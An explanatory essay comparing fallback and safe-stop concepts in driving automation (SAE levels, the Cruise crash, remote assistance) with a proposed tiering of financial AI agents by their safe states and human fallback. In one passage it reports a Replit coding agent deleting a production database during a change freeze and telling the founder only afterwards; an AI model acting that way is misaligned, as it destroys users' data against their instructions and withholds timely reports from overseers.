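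In practice, the difference between a minimal risk condition and failure mitigation can be very small. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry paper based on the 2018 edition of the standard, classifies several kinds of stop in the travel lane. If redundant sensors contradict one another and the system commands a stop, the consortium calls the result a minimal risk condition. If a swarm of insects blinds many sensors at once and incapacitates the system, the same kind of stop is failure mitigation. Other motorists would have to swerve round the car in both cases and couldn't tell which had happened.

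### A safe stop is not a finished trip

Level 4 guarantees that the car can reach a minimal risk condition without a person, but not that it will reach the passenger's destination or ever move again without help. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down on a closed campus and parks at the side of the road. A remote driver then does all the driving back to its yard. The vehicle's automated feature is still at Level 4 because the remote driver took over only after the vehicle had made itself safe.

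A car that needs remote help only after it has stopped safely can be at Level 4, but one that needs help in order to stop safely is at Level 3. An assessor could test this by imagining that nobody answers the car's call for help. A Level 4 robotaxi stuck at roadworks would be a nuisance, and its passenger would be late or have to walk, but the car would remain in a stable stop.

Under the standard, the form of a minimal risk condition depends on the failure, the operating domain and the conditions at the time, and the car may simply stop in its current travel path. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium prefers a "park vehicle" stop outside the traffic lanes but accepts a "stop-in-path" when the car can't do better, for example because of a broken axle, a flooded road, or traffic so slow that the car's reserve battery runs out before it can reach the roadside. If an obstruction blocks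 a one-way road with no usable shoulder, the consortium considers it best for the car to stop where it is and wait until someone clears the obstruction or the fleet operator deals with it.

That nearly describes the robotaxi waiting at the cones, and it supports Waymo's side of the dispute. A car can be at Level 4 even if it stops in its lane several times a day and waits for a person to send it a path, because the definition doesn't limit how often it may stop or how long it may wait. Whether the car provides a decent taxi service and what happens when hundreds of cars stop at once are separate questions.

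### Smith's objection

All of this puts a good deal of weight on the words "minimal risk condition". Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar whose work the standard cites, argued in a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that the term is ambiguous. It can mean the best state that a particular system is able to reach, or the state that a car in that situation ought to reach. He proposed separate names for them:

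- The **attainable** minimal risk condition is what the car can achieve given the limits of its automated system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
- The **expected** minimal risk condition is what the car should achieve given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, with no allowance for the limits of the automated system.

He illustrates the difference with three Level 4 cars that stop in a traffic lane. One has a broken driveshaft and can't get to the shoulder. Another is on a narrow road that a blizzard has made impassable for everybody. In both cases, no system could do more than stop in the lane, so the attainable and the expected condition are the same. The third car has hit a deer and lost critical sensors. It can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in the lane, which may well be its best choice. But there is a shoulder and the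 car itself could still roll to it, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, and Smith concludes that the automated system has failed.

The consortium would presumably be more lenient about the deer case, since its paper allows a stop in the lane after a large conflict between sensors. Smith wants the case to count as a failure, but he doesn't think the failure necessarily deserves blame or shows that the maker picked the wrong level.

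His main argument is that if a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach under its present limits, a system that can only stop in its own lane reaches that condition every time it stops. Since Level 4 requires a system to reach its minimal risk condition without a person, any system that reliably stops the car somehow would be at Level 4. The definition of Level 4 would then be a tautology, and there would be no Level 3. Yet the textbook Level 3 feature has long been one that at least stops the car when the driver doesn't respond, but doesn't consistently move it to the shoulder.

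SAE International partly answers this by classifying such a stop as failure mitigation, which is a function of the vehicle rather than of the automated driving system. That keeps the textbook feature at Level 3, but mainly by labelling, because a maker could move the same braking routine into the automated driving system and claim that it now achieves a minimal risk condition.

The standard's example of the hard shoulder also seems to depend on Smith's stricter meaning, because a missing shoulder would be no obstacle if a stop in the lane always counted. The 2021 edition tightened the definition slightly. The 2018 SAE International text called a minimal risk condition just "a condition", and the revision added that it must be stable and stopped, but didn't specify where.

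Under Smith's proposal, a car should at minimum stop outside the active lanes unless its surroundings or some part of the vehicle other than the automated system prevents it. The human is responsible for getting the car there at Level 3, and the system is responsible at Level 4. A maker couldn't lower this minimum by building a worse system. For example, if a car without adequate backup power lost its main supply, it would still be expected to stop outside the active lanes, even if the power loss made that impossible.

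Smith acknowledges that the proposal has a drawback, because someone has to decide where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. He asks whether a brake actuator is part of the automated system, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car would have the same part. There may be no clear answer for a vehicle designed from scratch for automation. He makes a fair point that the standard already relies on this distinction when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle.

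Under the proposal, if cones and parked cars left the robotaxi at the roadworks nowhere to pull in, it could only be expected to stop in its lane. But if there were a free space at the kerb and the car stayed in the lane because its software couldn't interpret the scene, it would fall short of the expected condition. One such stop would be a failure of a Level 4 system. If such stops were routine, the company's claim to Level 4 would be much harder to defend, because on Smith's account the claim is a promise that the system will *reliably* reach that condition. The remote helper would then be making up for a missing part of the fallback as well as helping the car continue its trip.

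### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Smith's minimum and the consortium's preference both favour moving the vehicle out of traffic. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, injured a woman while trying to do that.

The main public account is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. A human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian and launched her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane, and the Cruise car hit her too. It stopped after detecting her, as Fortune (2024) reported, but then began what the company called a pullover manoeuvre and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it. She was severely injured.

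The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the car correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the impact, but then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. A mapping error also contributed, as the car was already in the outermost lane but did not register this. Cruise changed the software and filed a recall in November.

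Cruise and General Motors commissioned Quinn Emanuel's report, and Cruise hired Exponent, so neither firm is fully independent. Quinn Emanuel mostly examined what Cruise had told regulators and expressly left the safety of the cars to others. The central facts don't seem to be in dispute, though. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and wrote in its order that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

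The crash makes it hard to rank stops by location. Leaving the traffic lane is usually safer than blocking it, but here it would have been safer for the car to stay where it was. Smith's definition can cover this case with hindsight, because a person under the car is part of the surroundings and prevents it from moving, so a stop in the lane is the expected condition. But the software had to choose without information that she was there, and even a good procedure for reaching a safe state can be applied to the wrong emergency.

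Defenders of the standard reply that a minimal risk condition only has to *reduce* the risk of a crash, and no stop removes it. A car on a hard shoulder can still be hit by a lorry. If one terrible outcome were enough to show that a system lacked a safe stop, no system would be at Level 4, and no human driver would pass the same test. On this view, the crash exposed a serious defect in Cruise's software but did not change the system's level.

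That seems right as a reading of the standard, but it shows how little "reduce the risk" guarantees. The definition doesn't specify what the risk should be compared with. Pulling over was probably less dangerous than continuing the trip, but far more dangerous than staying still. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash. Pulling over might have met it by making a further collision with other traffic less likely, even though it did terrible harm to the person under the car. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium had pointed out in 2019 that the standard sets no acceptance criteria for a minimal risk condition in any given situation, and asked standards bodies to develop some for the choice between parking and stopping in the lane.

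Level 4 would have allowed a person to check. A robotaxi could be designed to stop after any collision and stay put until a remote helper had looked through its cameras and perhaps asked someone at the scene to look underneath. It would depend on human help after every collision but could still be Level 4, because it would have stopped by itself before requesting help.

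## Fallback and safe states for software agents

Most scales for software agents grade who does the work but don't specify what happens when the agent gets stuck. The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated as a working draft in September 2026, covers both. It is meant for financial firms and sponsored by MLCommons, a nonprofit that began by testing the speed of AI hardware and software. MLCommons (2025) had earlier asked researchers and companies what evaluations they would need before approving the launch of an agent that could place an order or issue a refund.

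A Profile describes a single deployment and makes one claim about it, which Hsu and colleagues write as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

*D* is the deployment, *T* its autonomy tier and *O* its operating domain. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, and *C* is its control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent. The firm claims that the agent works reliably within all of these limits together. A test can disprove each part of this claim. For example, the part about the domain is false if the agent keeps operating after leaving that domain.

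### The tiers

Hsu and colleagues define each tier by what the agent does and by who or what provides the fallback when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | None needed, since the person is the operator | A tool drafts a summary of an earnings call and an analyst publishes it under her own name |
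| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, continuously | A bank's relationship manager asks for a draft email about a fee change, edits it and sends it |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, continuously | A loan agent checks income and credit history and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to a system |
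| T3 | Handles the whole task and requests help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a request and a handoff | A trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts and escalates any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern |
| T4 | Works without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its envelope | The system, which enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | A card-fraud model approves or declines a payment within milliseconds under pre-set rules |

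An agent can also have the status U, for unprofiled, when nobody has specified its envelope, its fallback or the limits on its actions. The firm then has to fix the gap, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk. Hsu and colleagues also want to treat claims without evidence as unprofiled. If a shop sent its odd refund claims to an inbox nobody reads, its agent would probably be classed as U, even if the shop's paperwork named a clerk to handle them.

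The evidence can also change a tier. If approvals at T2 have become automatic, the deployment counts as T3 whatever its settings require.

The other axes describe the setting. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance for the operating domain, and expect an agent to notice when it has left its own domain. For example, a market research agent should refuse instructions about margin calls. The control envelope draws on 55 named safeguards, such as spending caps, approval gates and a tested off-switch. The Profile records which safeguards a firm has chosen and tests whether they are real, but it doesn't prescribe any.

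Singapore's central bank has proposed a more prescriptive framework, SAFR, which assesses an agent's proposed actions before they run. It isn't binding either. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

### Safe states in software

A road vehicle's minimal risk condition is always some kind of stop. Software has more options, and a state that is safe for one job can do harm in another. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running many agents, a customer-support assistant may give a limited answer when something goes wrong, while a safety-critical controller may halt. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), even halting can be wrong for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person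 or holding something hazardous. Such a robot may need to put its load down before it stops.

For the refund agent, the simplest safe state is to hold the transaction and leave the claim open.

An agent can also refuse one action and continue with other work. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework, describes a clinical agent that tries to open the records of patients outside its clinician's list. Controls move it into a restricted mode, where it can still summarise authorised charts but can't issue new queries or alter data. A refusal can do more damage than a hold, though, because a customer may take it as final and give up on a valid claim.

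If the agent has already acted, it may be able to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that records every action since the checkpoint that had effects elsewhere. It then runs an opposite action for each one, "if available", and restores the earlier state. Some actions have no opposite that the agent can run. The refund agent can delete a note from a claim file, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read, and it can only ask for a mistaken refund to be returned.

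Saving the agent's state lets it resume later, but saving the conversation alone isn't enough. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) also counts file versions, the claims the agent has retained, its action history, its checkpoints and its validation records as part of the state. The decisions to make before a restart are which saved state to reuse, which action to allow from it, and whether to continue at all.

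A correctly restored checkpoint can still be out of date. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of rollback in existing agent systems, finds that even a correct restore may combine states and outside effects that never coexisted. For example, if the refund agent saves its state, pays a claim and then crashes, the restored copy will show the claim as unpaid, and the agent will pay it again.

The last option is to hand the queue to a person, which depends on who is available. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "anchor-absence resilience" for a system's ability to carry on safely, reduce what it does or wait in a controlled state while the responsible person is away. "Takeoverability" is its term for whether a replacement can work out the current position, get the necessary permissions and restore service. For example, a stand-in clerk who takes over the refund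 queue can't clear it without access to the payment system.

### When stopping does harm

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. The first three columns below come from their draft, and the last gives an example of what an unplanned stop might leave behind.

| Class | Example | Reversibility | After an unplanned stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read, A2 Analyse | Read a case file, reconcile figures | Not applicable | Nothing, since the agent can start again |
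| A3 Draft, A4 Recommend | Draft a memo, suggest a decision | Fully reversible | An unfinished draft |
| A5 Write internally | Update a ticket | Reversible | A half-updated record |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible | A case closed in one system and open in another |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | A promise of a refund that never arrives |
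| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancel window | Partially reversible | A card that nobody unblocks |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire | Irreversible | A payment that may or may not have gone out |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | A report that misses its deadline |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | A temporary permission left in place |
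| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents | Amplifying | Sub-agents that carry on without supervision |

An agent can safely stop after reading a file because nothing outside the agent has changed. Stopping during a payment is safe only up to a certain point. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a work in progress posted with the IETF, the internet standards body, describes the usual path: the agent writes an instruction with the amount and payee, signs and submits it, and a payment engine moves the funds. The refund agent can safely stop at any point before it submits the instruction. After that, stopping the agent doesn't stop the payment. If the agent loses its connection before a reply arrives, it can't determine whether the customer has her refund. It may pay her twice if it tries again, and she may get nothing if it gives up.

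King Yew C recommends an established remedy for duplicate payments in a comment letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The agent supplies a key with each payment instruction, and the receiving system records the key with the result. The system should then recognise a repeated instruction and avoid a second payment, so the agent can stop in the middle of a payment and sort it out later.

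The classes are less helpful when there is a deadline, because they are based on the harm of taking an action, not the harm of leaving it undone. Reading is in the lowest class, but an agent that reads a suspicious transaction record and then freezes may cause the bank to miss a reporting deadline. A trade with a cancel window is reversible only until the window closes, so an agent that places one and then waits loses the chance to undo it.

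Some jobs have no neutral option. A card-fraud model has milliseconds to approve or decline a payment, and if it does neither, the customer's payment is in effect declined. The bank has to decide in advance whether it would rather risk stranding an honest customer abroad or paying a thief, and that decision determines the model's "safe state".

### Stopping first and then asking

Suppose the refund agent finds an odd claim, leaves it unpaid, puts it in the clerk's queue and moves on. It requests help when uncertain, which is how Hsu and colleagues describe T3, but it also reaches a safe state by itself, which is the T4 fallback.

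Under the driving standard, a car that can stop safely by itself may then request help and still be at Level 4.

Hsu and colleagues' text on the boundary also suggests that the agent is T4. At T4, they write, what matters is whether the safe state limits the damage, and no longer whether a person can intervene effectively. Leaving a claim unpaid while the clerk is away does limited damage. However, a T4 agent works with "no contemporaneous approval", and if the clerk approves the claim and the agent then pays it, she has given that kind of approval. "Notified afterwards" also sounds more like a report of something finished than a question awaiting an answer.

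The examples don't settle the matter. The trade-surveillance agent is at T3 because it escalates some alerts, but an alert that nobody reads may stay open, like an unpaid claim. Whether that is safe depends on what the trader does in the meantime. The draft's three longer examples (a coding agent, a financial-crime agent and an agent for payment exceptions) are all at T2.

There is a reasonable case for T3. A manager who reads "T4" may conclude that the work needs no staff and dismiss the clerks, and frozen claims would then pile up. Hsu and colleagues also place the risk of T3 in the handoff, and this agent has one. But T3 would put it in the same tier as an agent that leaves a payment half done until somebody takes over, and only that second agent needs a person awake overnight.

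That seems decisive, since the tiers are supposed to show who provides the fallback. The draft could settle the case by separating the help an agent needs to stay safe from the help it needs to finish:

- **T3:** when the agent cannot continue, a person must respond in order to prevent harm.
- **T4:** when the agent cannot continue, it reaches a defined and tested safe state without a person and can stay there for a stated time. It may then ask a person to help finish the task.

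The stated time accounts for deadlines. The driving standard doesn't limit how long a car may wait, but a refund claim that can safely wait on Monday may miss its deadline by Friday. The draft would also need to limit "no contemporaneous approval" to what the agent does before it asks for help.

Hsu and colleagues require the T4 system to reach its safe state "to the extent possible", which has the same ambiguity that Bryant Walker Smith found in the driving standard in his Stanford Center for Internet and Society post. If the phrase means possible for that particular agent, a badly built agent that can only log an error and crash would qualify. A list of excused failures, such as the loss of the whole data centre, would be harder to abuse.

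### Three versions of the refund agent

The shop could build three versions of its agent that pay ordinary claims the same way and differ only in how they handle unusual ones, such as a disputed delivery.

| Version | If no clerk ever answers | Tier in the draft as written | Tier with the clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the money and asks | The claim stays open and the customer waits | T3 or T4 | T4, for as long as waiting is harmless |
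| Pays and flags the claim | The customer keeps the money | T4 if the shop's rules limit such payments, otherwise U | The same |
| Asks, and the claim expires without an answer | The customer loses the claim | T3 | T3 |

The version that holds the money is most like a robotaxi waiting at the cones. Its grade depends on the wait being harmless, and a customer who is owed a large sum might dispute that after a month. The shop could state how long a wait it considers harmless, say ten days, and test what the agent does on the eleventh.

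The version that **pays and flags** seems to have the best claim to T4, because nobody approves the payment and a person hears about it afterwards. A rule that the shop has set beforehand, such as paying doubtful claims of up to £20, can justify T4 by making the payment part of the agent's ordinary work. Without such a rule, the agent is taking an irreversible action despite its doubts. Paying isn't a safe state, so even with the rule the agent needs a tested safe state for real failures, such as a payment system that stops responding.

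With 10,000 claims a month, 4% of them odd, that rule would cost the shop at most 400 × £20 = £8,000 a month, even if every odd claim were false. This assumes the number of odd claims stays constant. Dishonest customers may learn that a denial gets them £20, and King Yew C warns that an automated defect can repeat unattended until something stops it, so the shop would also need a cap on the total. Hsu and colleagues' catalogue of controls includes caps on the value, volume and speed of transactions.

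Without such limits, telling the clerk afterwards achieves little. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents and concludes that what people can stop or undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. In one incident, a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes and told him only after the deletion was complete. The incidents come from public repositories, so they can't show how common such failures are.

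Until the deadline passes, the version whose claims expire looks the same as the one that holds the money. In both, the agent has stopped, no money has moved, and a question is waiting for the clerk. But if claims expire and the clerk is ill that week, an honest customer loses a refund. A person has to act to prevent that, so the agent in that version is at T3.

The shop could raise this version to T4 without improving the agent's judgement by choosing a default that doesn't penalize the customer for the clerk's absence. It could let customers reopen expired claims, or automatically pay small claims when time runs out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* likewise allows a deferred decision to time out into a rollback, but a rollback wouldn't help here because there is no payment to reverse.

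The versions also protect different people. Holding the money protects the shop from a false claim, while paying at once spares an honest customer a wait. Hsu and colleagues record the effect on customers and the market separately from the tier, so a Profile could show this difference even when two versions have the same tier.

### Software or a person as the fallback

Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 deployment may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable person behind it, and the refund agents show how. If the clerk is away for a week, the T4 agent holds the money and delays some refunds, while the T3 agent denies them because the claims expire. The T4 agent does less harm because its fallback doesn't depend on the clerk.

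A safe state only helps if something triggers it, and an agent that mistakes a forged receipt for a genuine one has no reason to stop. A clerk might spot the forgery, but only if the claim reached her. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* does not assume that one mechanism can recognise every kind of problem. Evidence for T4 therefore has to cover what triggers the safe state as well as the state itself. Hsu and colleagues ask for proof that the system can halt dangerous actions, limit damage, preserve important data, roll back changes and recover fully.

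The draft is a proposal with no field results, so it hasn't yet shown that any deployment can supply this proof. It describes the next step as empirical. Even a completed Profile may prove little at first. At the lowest of the draft's three levels of assurance, a firm compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without anyone running the agent, so a T4 grade means only that the firm believes its agent has a safe state.

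Their plan starts with the vocabulary. Reviewers would classify shared examples independently, and the vocabulary would succeed if two institutions described the same deployment in the same words. An agent that holds the money and then asks for human help would be a good example to include, since two careful reviewers could use the current table and assign it to different tiers.

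## Remote advice, approval and control

A robotaxi that stops at roadworks and calls for help may need a single fact or somebody to drive it. Intermediate kinds of help differ in who plans the next movement, who carries it out and who can refuse it.

| What the helper supplies | Example | Who plans | Who executes | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The object in the lane is an empty bag | The car | The car | The car, though it may be unable to check the fact |
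| A choice among options | The car offers two ways round the cones and she picks one | The car drafts, the helper selects | The car | Either |
| Approval | The car proposes to cross the centre line and she agrees | The car | The car | Either |
| A new path | She draws a line between the cones | The helper draws the path, the car sets speed and timing | The car | The car |
| A command to move | She tells a stopped car to creep forward | The helper | The car, once she starts the movement | Depends on the design |
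| Remote driving | She steers and brakes from a desk | The helper | The helper | The helper can overrule the car |

Approval gives a car permission to carry out a plan it has already made, unlike information, which only adds to what the car knows. A car might be able to cross a solid line but still have to wait for permission. German law has provided for this kind of approval since May 2021. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) describes the law's "technical supervisor", who can deactivate a vehicle, authorise a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or suggest a different one.

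Bogdoll and colleagues compared the terms that companies, researchers and governments use for remote help and found no common vocabulary. Argo AI's "remote guidance" operators could only authorise something the car had recommended. Voyage used one name for a service in which staff could tell a car to proceed or give it a path. If neither was enough, they could drive it from a desk with controls for steering, throttle and brakes. Schitz and colleagues tested a method in which the person marks out a corridor rather than an exact path, and the car computes a collision-free route inside it.

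The refund clerk can help in much the same ways. She can tell the agent that the courier's photograph shows the wrong door and leave it to decide the claim. She can also pick one of three outcomes it offers, approve a payment it proposes, set a different amount, or order it to pay. Or she can settle the claim herself in the payment system, in which case the agent has only passed on a file.

### Assistance and driving in J3016

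SAE International added definitions of remote assistance and remote driving to J3016 in 2021. A reseller now lists a September 2026 edition (SAE International, *SAE J3016*, 2026), so the 2021 wording may be out of date.

Bogdoll and colleagues quote a 2021 definition of remote assistance as the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information" that lets a trip continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it can't manage. The ADS performs the whole driving task throughout. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all of" the driving task, or of its fallback, by a remote driver. A person who takes over only the steering is therefore a remote driver.

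The two definitions also differ in who has the final say, because an ADS can reject an assistant's advice but a remote driver can overrule the ADS. BSI (2023), the British standards body, records an earlier version of its own definition, adapted from J3016 in 2022. In that version, a remote driver does or completes the watching and responding, and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed.

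These labels describe what a person is doing at a given moment, not her job title. FAME's *Remote assistant* (2024), an entry in a European glossary, notes that a remote assistant may also do other fleet work. If she has the equipment to drive the car, she can switch from assistant to remote driver within minutes.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, called the distinction between steering a vehicle remotely and sending it instructions one of the thorniest issues in the revision. In *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), an interview published by SAE International, she describes a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. Wendling says the vehicle is at Level 3 if a person at the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, and at Level 4 if the person sends instructions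 and the vehicle makes the manoeuvre itself.

The joystick half of her example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the standard. SAE International's broken-down delivery vehicle remains at Level 4 when a remote driver takes it back to its yard, because it had already made itself safe. One could argue the same for a vehicle waiting behind a parked car, which has presumably stopped by itself. Bogdoll and colleagues give another answer, that a Level 4 system drops to Level 1 or 2 when it needs remote driving to recover.

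Part of the disagreement is about what to grade. Bogdoll and colleagues grade the moment when the person is driving, while Wendling seems to grade the design. If a company plans for somebody to drive its vehicles past every double-parked car, its system needs a driver within its own operating domain. The delivery vehicle needs one only after a breakdown. A rare need for remote driving doesn't seem to rule out Level 4. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes, includes remote driving "under very limited conditions".

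### A remote person who must be ready to take over

A Level 3 system needs a fallback-ready user, who must take over when the system can't continue but doesn't have to be in the car. SAE International's 2018 edition already listed "fallback-ready user" among the roles a remote person can have. A remote user who performs the fallback becomes a remote driver.

A fallback-ready user's job can look exactly like a remote assistant's, since both may sit at a desk waiting for a call. But only the fallback-ready user puts people in danger by answering late.

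In 2018 the committee disagreed about whether a driverless vehicle could be at Level 3 if its fallback-ready user was in a remote office. The 2018 edition reserves the term "ADS-dedicated vehicle", which means a vehicle that only an ADS is meant to operate, for Levels 4 and 5. After "considerable debate" the committee kept this restriction and postponed the Level 3 question to the next revision, which it was to write jointly with ISO.

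The 2018 definitions don't settle whether a car that relies on remote help is driverless. An operation counts as driverless if nobody *on board* is a driver or a fallback-ready user, so an empty car with a fallback-ready person in an office would qualify. Yet the same edition describes an ADS-dedicated vehicle as truly driverless, which is an odd description of a car that relies on a person to get it out of trouble.

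Wendling's example suggests that the supporters of Level 3 prevailed in 2021, since she calls the joystick vehicle ADS-dedicated and puts it at Level 3. If so, an empty driver's seat doesn't show that a robotaxi is at Level 4, and passengers would have to ask what happens when no remote operator responds.

A fallback-ready user in a remote office can't feel the car pull to one side when a part breaks, so the car would have to detect such faults and report them. Bogdoll and colleagues summarise a report by Cummings and colleagues, who don't consider remote takeover at Level 3 reasonable because they regard network delays and human reaction times as critical. Wendling's account of Level 3 reduces this problem somewhat, because it requires the vehicle to manage every situation that is both urgent and dangerous before it hands over to anyone.

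### The consortium, British and UN texts

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, tried to clear up the confusion with *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (SAE International, 2023). It describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". It uses "trigger" to mean a circumstance beyond what the automated driving system (ADS) was built to handle. When one occurs, the ADS is designed to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can request help.

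The driverless-truck company Aurora led the work on these definitions, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Aurora says that under the best practice, a remote assistant can't perform safety-critical functions, and the automated driving system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* quotes Koopman, who concludes that the vehicle itself retains full responsibility for safe operation. A company that adopts the best practice can therefore hardly blame a crash on an assistant who was slow to answer.

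BSI moved away from SAE International's wording in April 2023, when it adapted a definition of remote driving from the Law Commission's advice to the British government. A person now counts as a remote driver if she does any one of these things from beyond line of sight:

- steering
- braking
- removing a brake
- accelerating
- monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention"

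BSI's list of what makes someone a remote driver is broader in some ways than SAE International's J3016. It includes releasing a brake, or watching a screen with a hand near a stop button. But J3016 also counts someone who parks her car with a key fob while standing beside it, and BSI doesn't, because she can see the car.

Manoeuvre planning isn't on the British list, so a helper who draws a path is not driving, but it is less clear whether she is assisting. BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as giving information or advice to a vehicle, its occupants or other road users, and a note excludes the dynamic driving task. In J3016 that task includes manoeuvre planning, so on a strict reading she could fall outside both definitions. BSI surely didn't intend this, since another note allows an assistant to give the ADS revised goals or tasks.

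Other official texts use "remote intervention". *Remote intervention* (2024), from the French transport administration (DGITM), describes an August 2022 decree that separates the operator who carries out an intervention from a supervisor who checks that staff follow the procedures. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also contains elements of a definition.

Draft guidance from a UN working group on automated driving also stated that members had not reached consensus on what "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to replace that statement. Under the proposal, the two terms mean the same thing and cover cases where the ADS requires "support for tactical functions" while it continues to perform the entire driving task. The proposal describes the area as developing and refers readers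 to J3016, the EU regulation, the consortium's best practice and ISO/PAS 26361, which it lists as upcoming. It would clarify the terms in the UN regulation but doesn't settle the boundary between support and driving.

### Is a new path part of the driving?

Under J3016, a helper who plans a manoeuvre might count as a remote driver, a difficulty the UN wording also raises. Manoeuvre planning is a tactical function in the driving task, and J3016 classes anyone who performs part of that task in real time as a remote driver. A Level 4 system, however, has to perform the entire task itself.

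Even help that consists of a single fact is hard to categorize. Bogdoll and colleagues list object classification among J3016's examples of remote assistance, but it is also one of the driving subtasks. They reason that an assistant may classify an object but can't provide the classification to the ADS, which has to classify the object itself. Taken literally, that would prevent the helper from telling the car about the empty bag, which is the only reason it called her. They concede that it is unclear how to class such help, but assign it to Levels 4 and 5.

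A defender of the definitions could reply that a new path is only a set of waypoints, and so a strategic choice that is not part of the driving task. Bogdoll and colleagues likewise describe Waymo's remote help as strategic input outside the driving task.

Classing waypoints as strategic works for a detour along another street but not for a path between traffic cones. In the 2018 edition, strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which route. Tactical effort includes deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes. Passing a double-parked car is overtaking, and steering round cones is much more like a lane change than a choice of route. If any string of waypoints counted as strategic, a person could place one every half-metre and in effect steer the car without counting as its driver. The UN proposal more accurately calls this support tactical.

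A better defence rests on the phrase "real-time". A helper can draw a path while the car stands still, and Bogdoll and colleagues point out that remote assistance has no real-time requirement for the human. If she took a minute, the only harm would be a delay for the passenger. But the 2018 edition also applies the driving task to a vehicle that is in an active lane and "either in motion or imminently so", which fits a car about to set off round the cones. And Waymo's ADS keeps driving and making decisions while a request is open, so an answer may concern a manoeuvre only seconds away.

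Companies mostly argue instead that the machine checks the advice and carries it out. The 2018 edition gives this some support. Under it, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, and neither is a motorist who flashes her headlamps to let someone overtake. Both create conditions that the ADS takes into account while it does the driving. Waymo's letter to a US senator describes a similar case, in which a car delayed taking a path suggested by a remote assistant because it had detected a cyclist who would shortly be in the way.

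The power to refuse a human's input can't be what separates assistance from driving, because software can also restrain a person who is plainly driving. Voyage's system, for example, could stop the car or cap its speed while a remote operator had the controls. The car's check may also miss the problem that led it to request help. If it can't tell which lane the cones closed, it must rely entirely on the helper's judgement about that. It can confirm that the proposed path is free of obstacles, but a path across freshly laid concrete may be free of obstacles too.

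The helper contributes to the plan, so the claim that "the ADS performs the entire driving task" is too strong. The car completes the plan by fitting the path to the traffic, setting its speed, watching the road and stopping if something changes.

SAE International's parking example helps show when a person's help becomes driving. A driver gets out and holds down a button on her key fob while the car moves itself into a space. The car steers and controls its speed, but she has to watch it and release the button if, for example, a dog runs into its path. That makes her a remote driver, and the feature is at Level 2. The car can't move safely unless she watches it as it moves, whereas a helper who has sent a path to a robotaxi can look away.

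By this test, a remote human who supplies a fact, a choice, an approval or a path is giving assistance, although each may contribute to a tactical decision. The definitions would be more accurate if they allowed for this, and required only that the ADS do all the watching and responding while the vehicle moves and be able to reject the advice. A command to move could be assistance or control, depending on whether the ADS or the human watches the vehicle's surroundings as it moves.

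### What seven companies told Senator Markey

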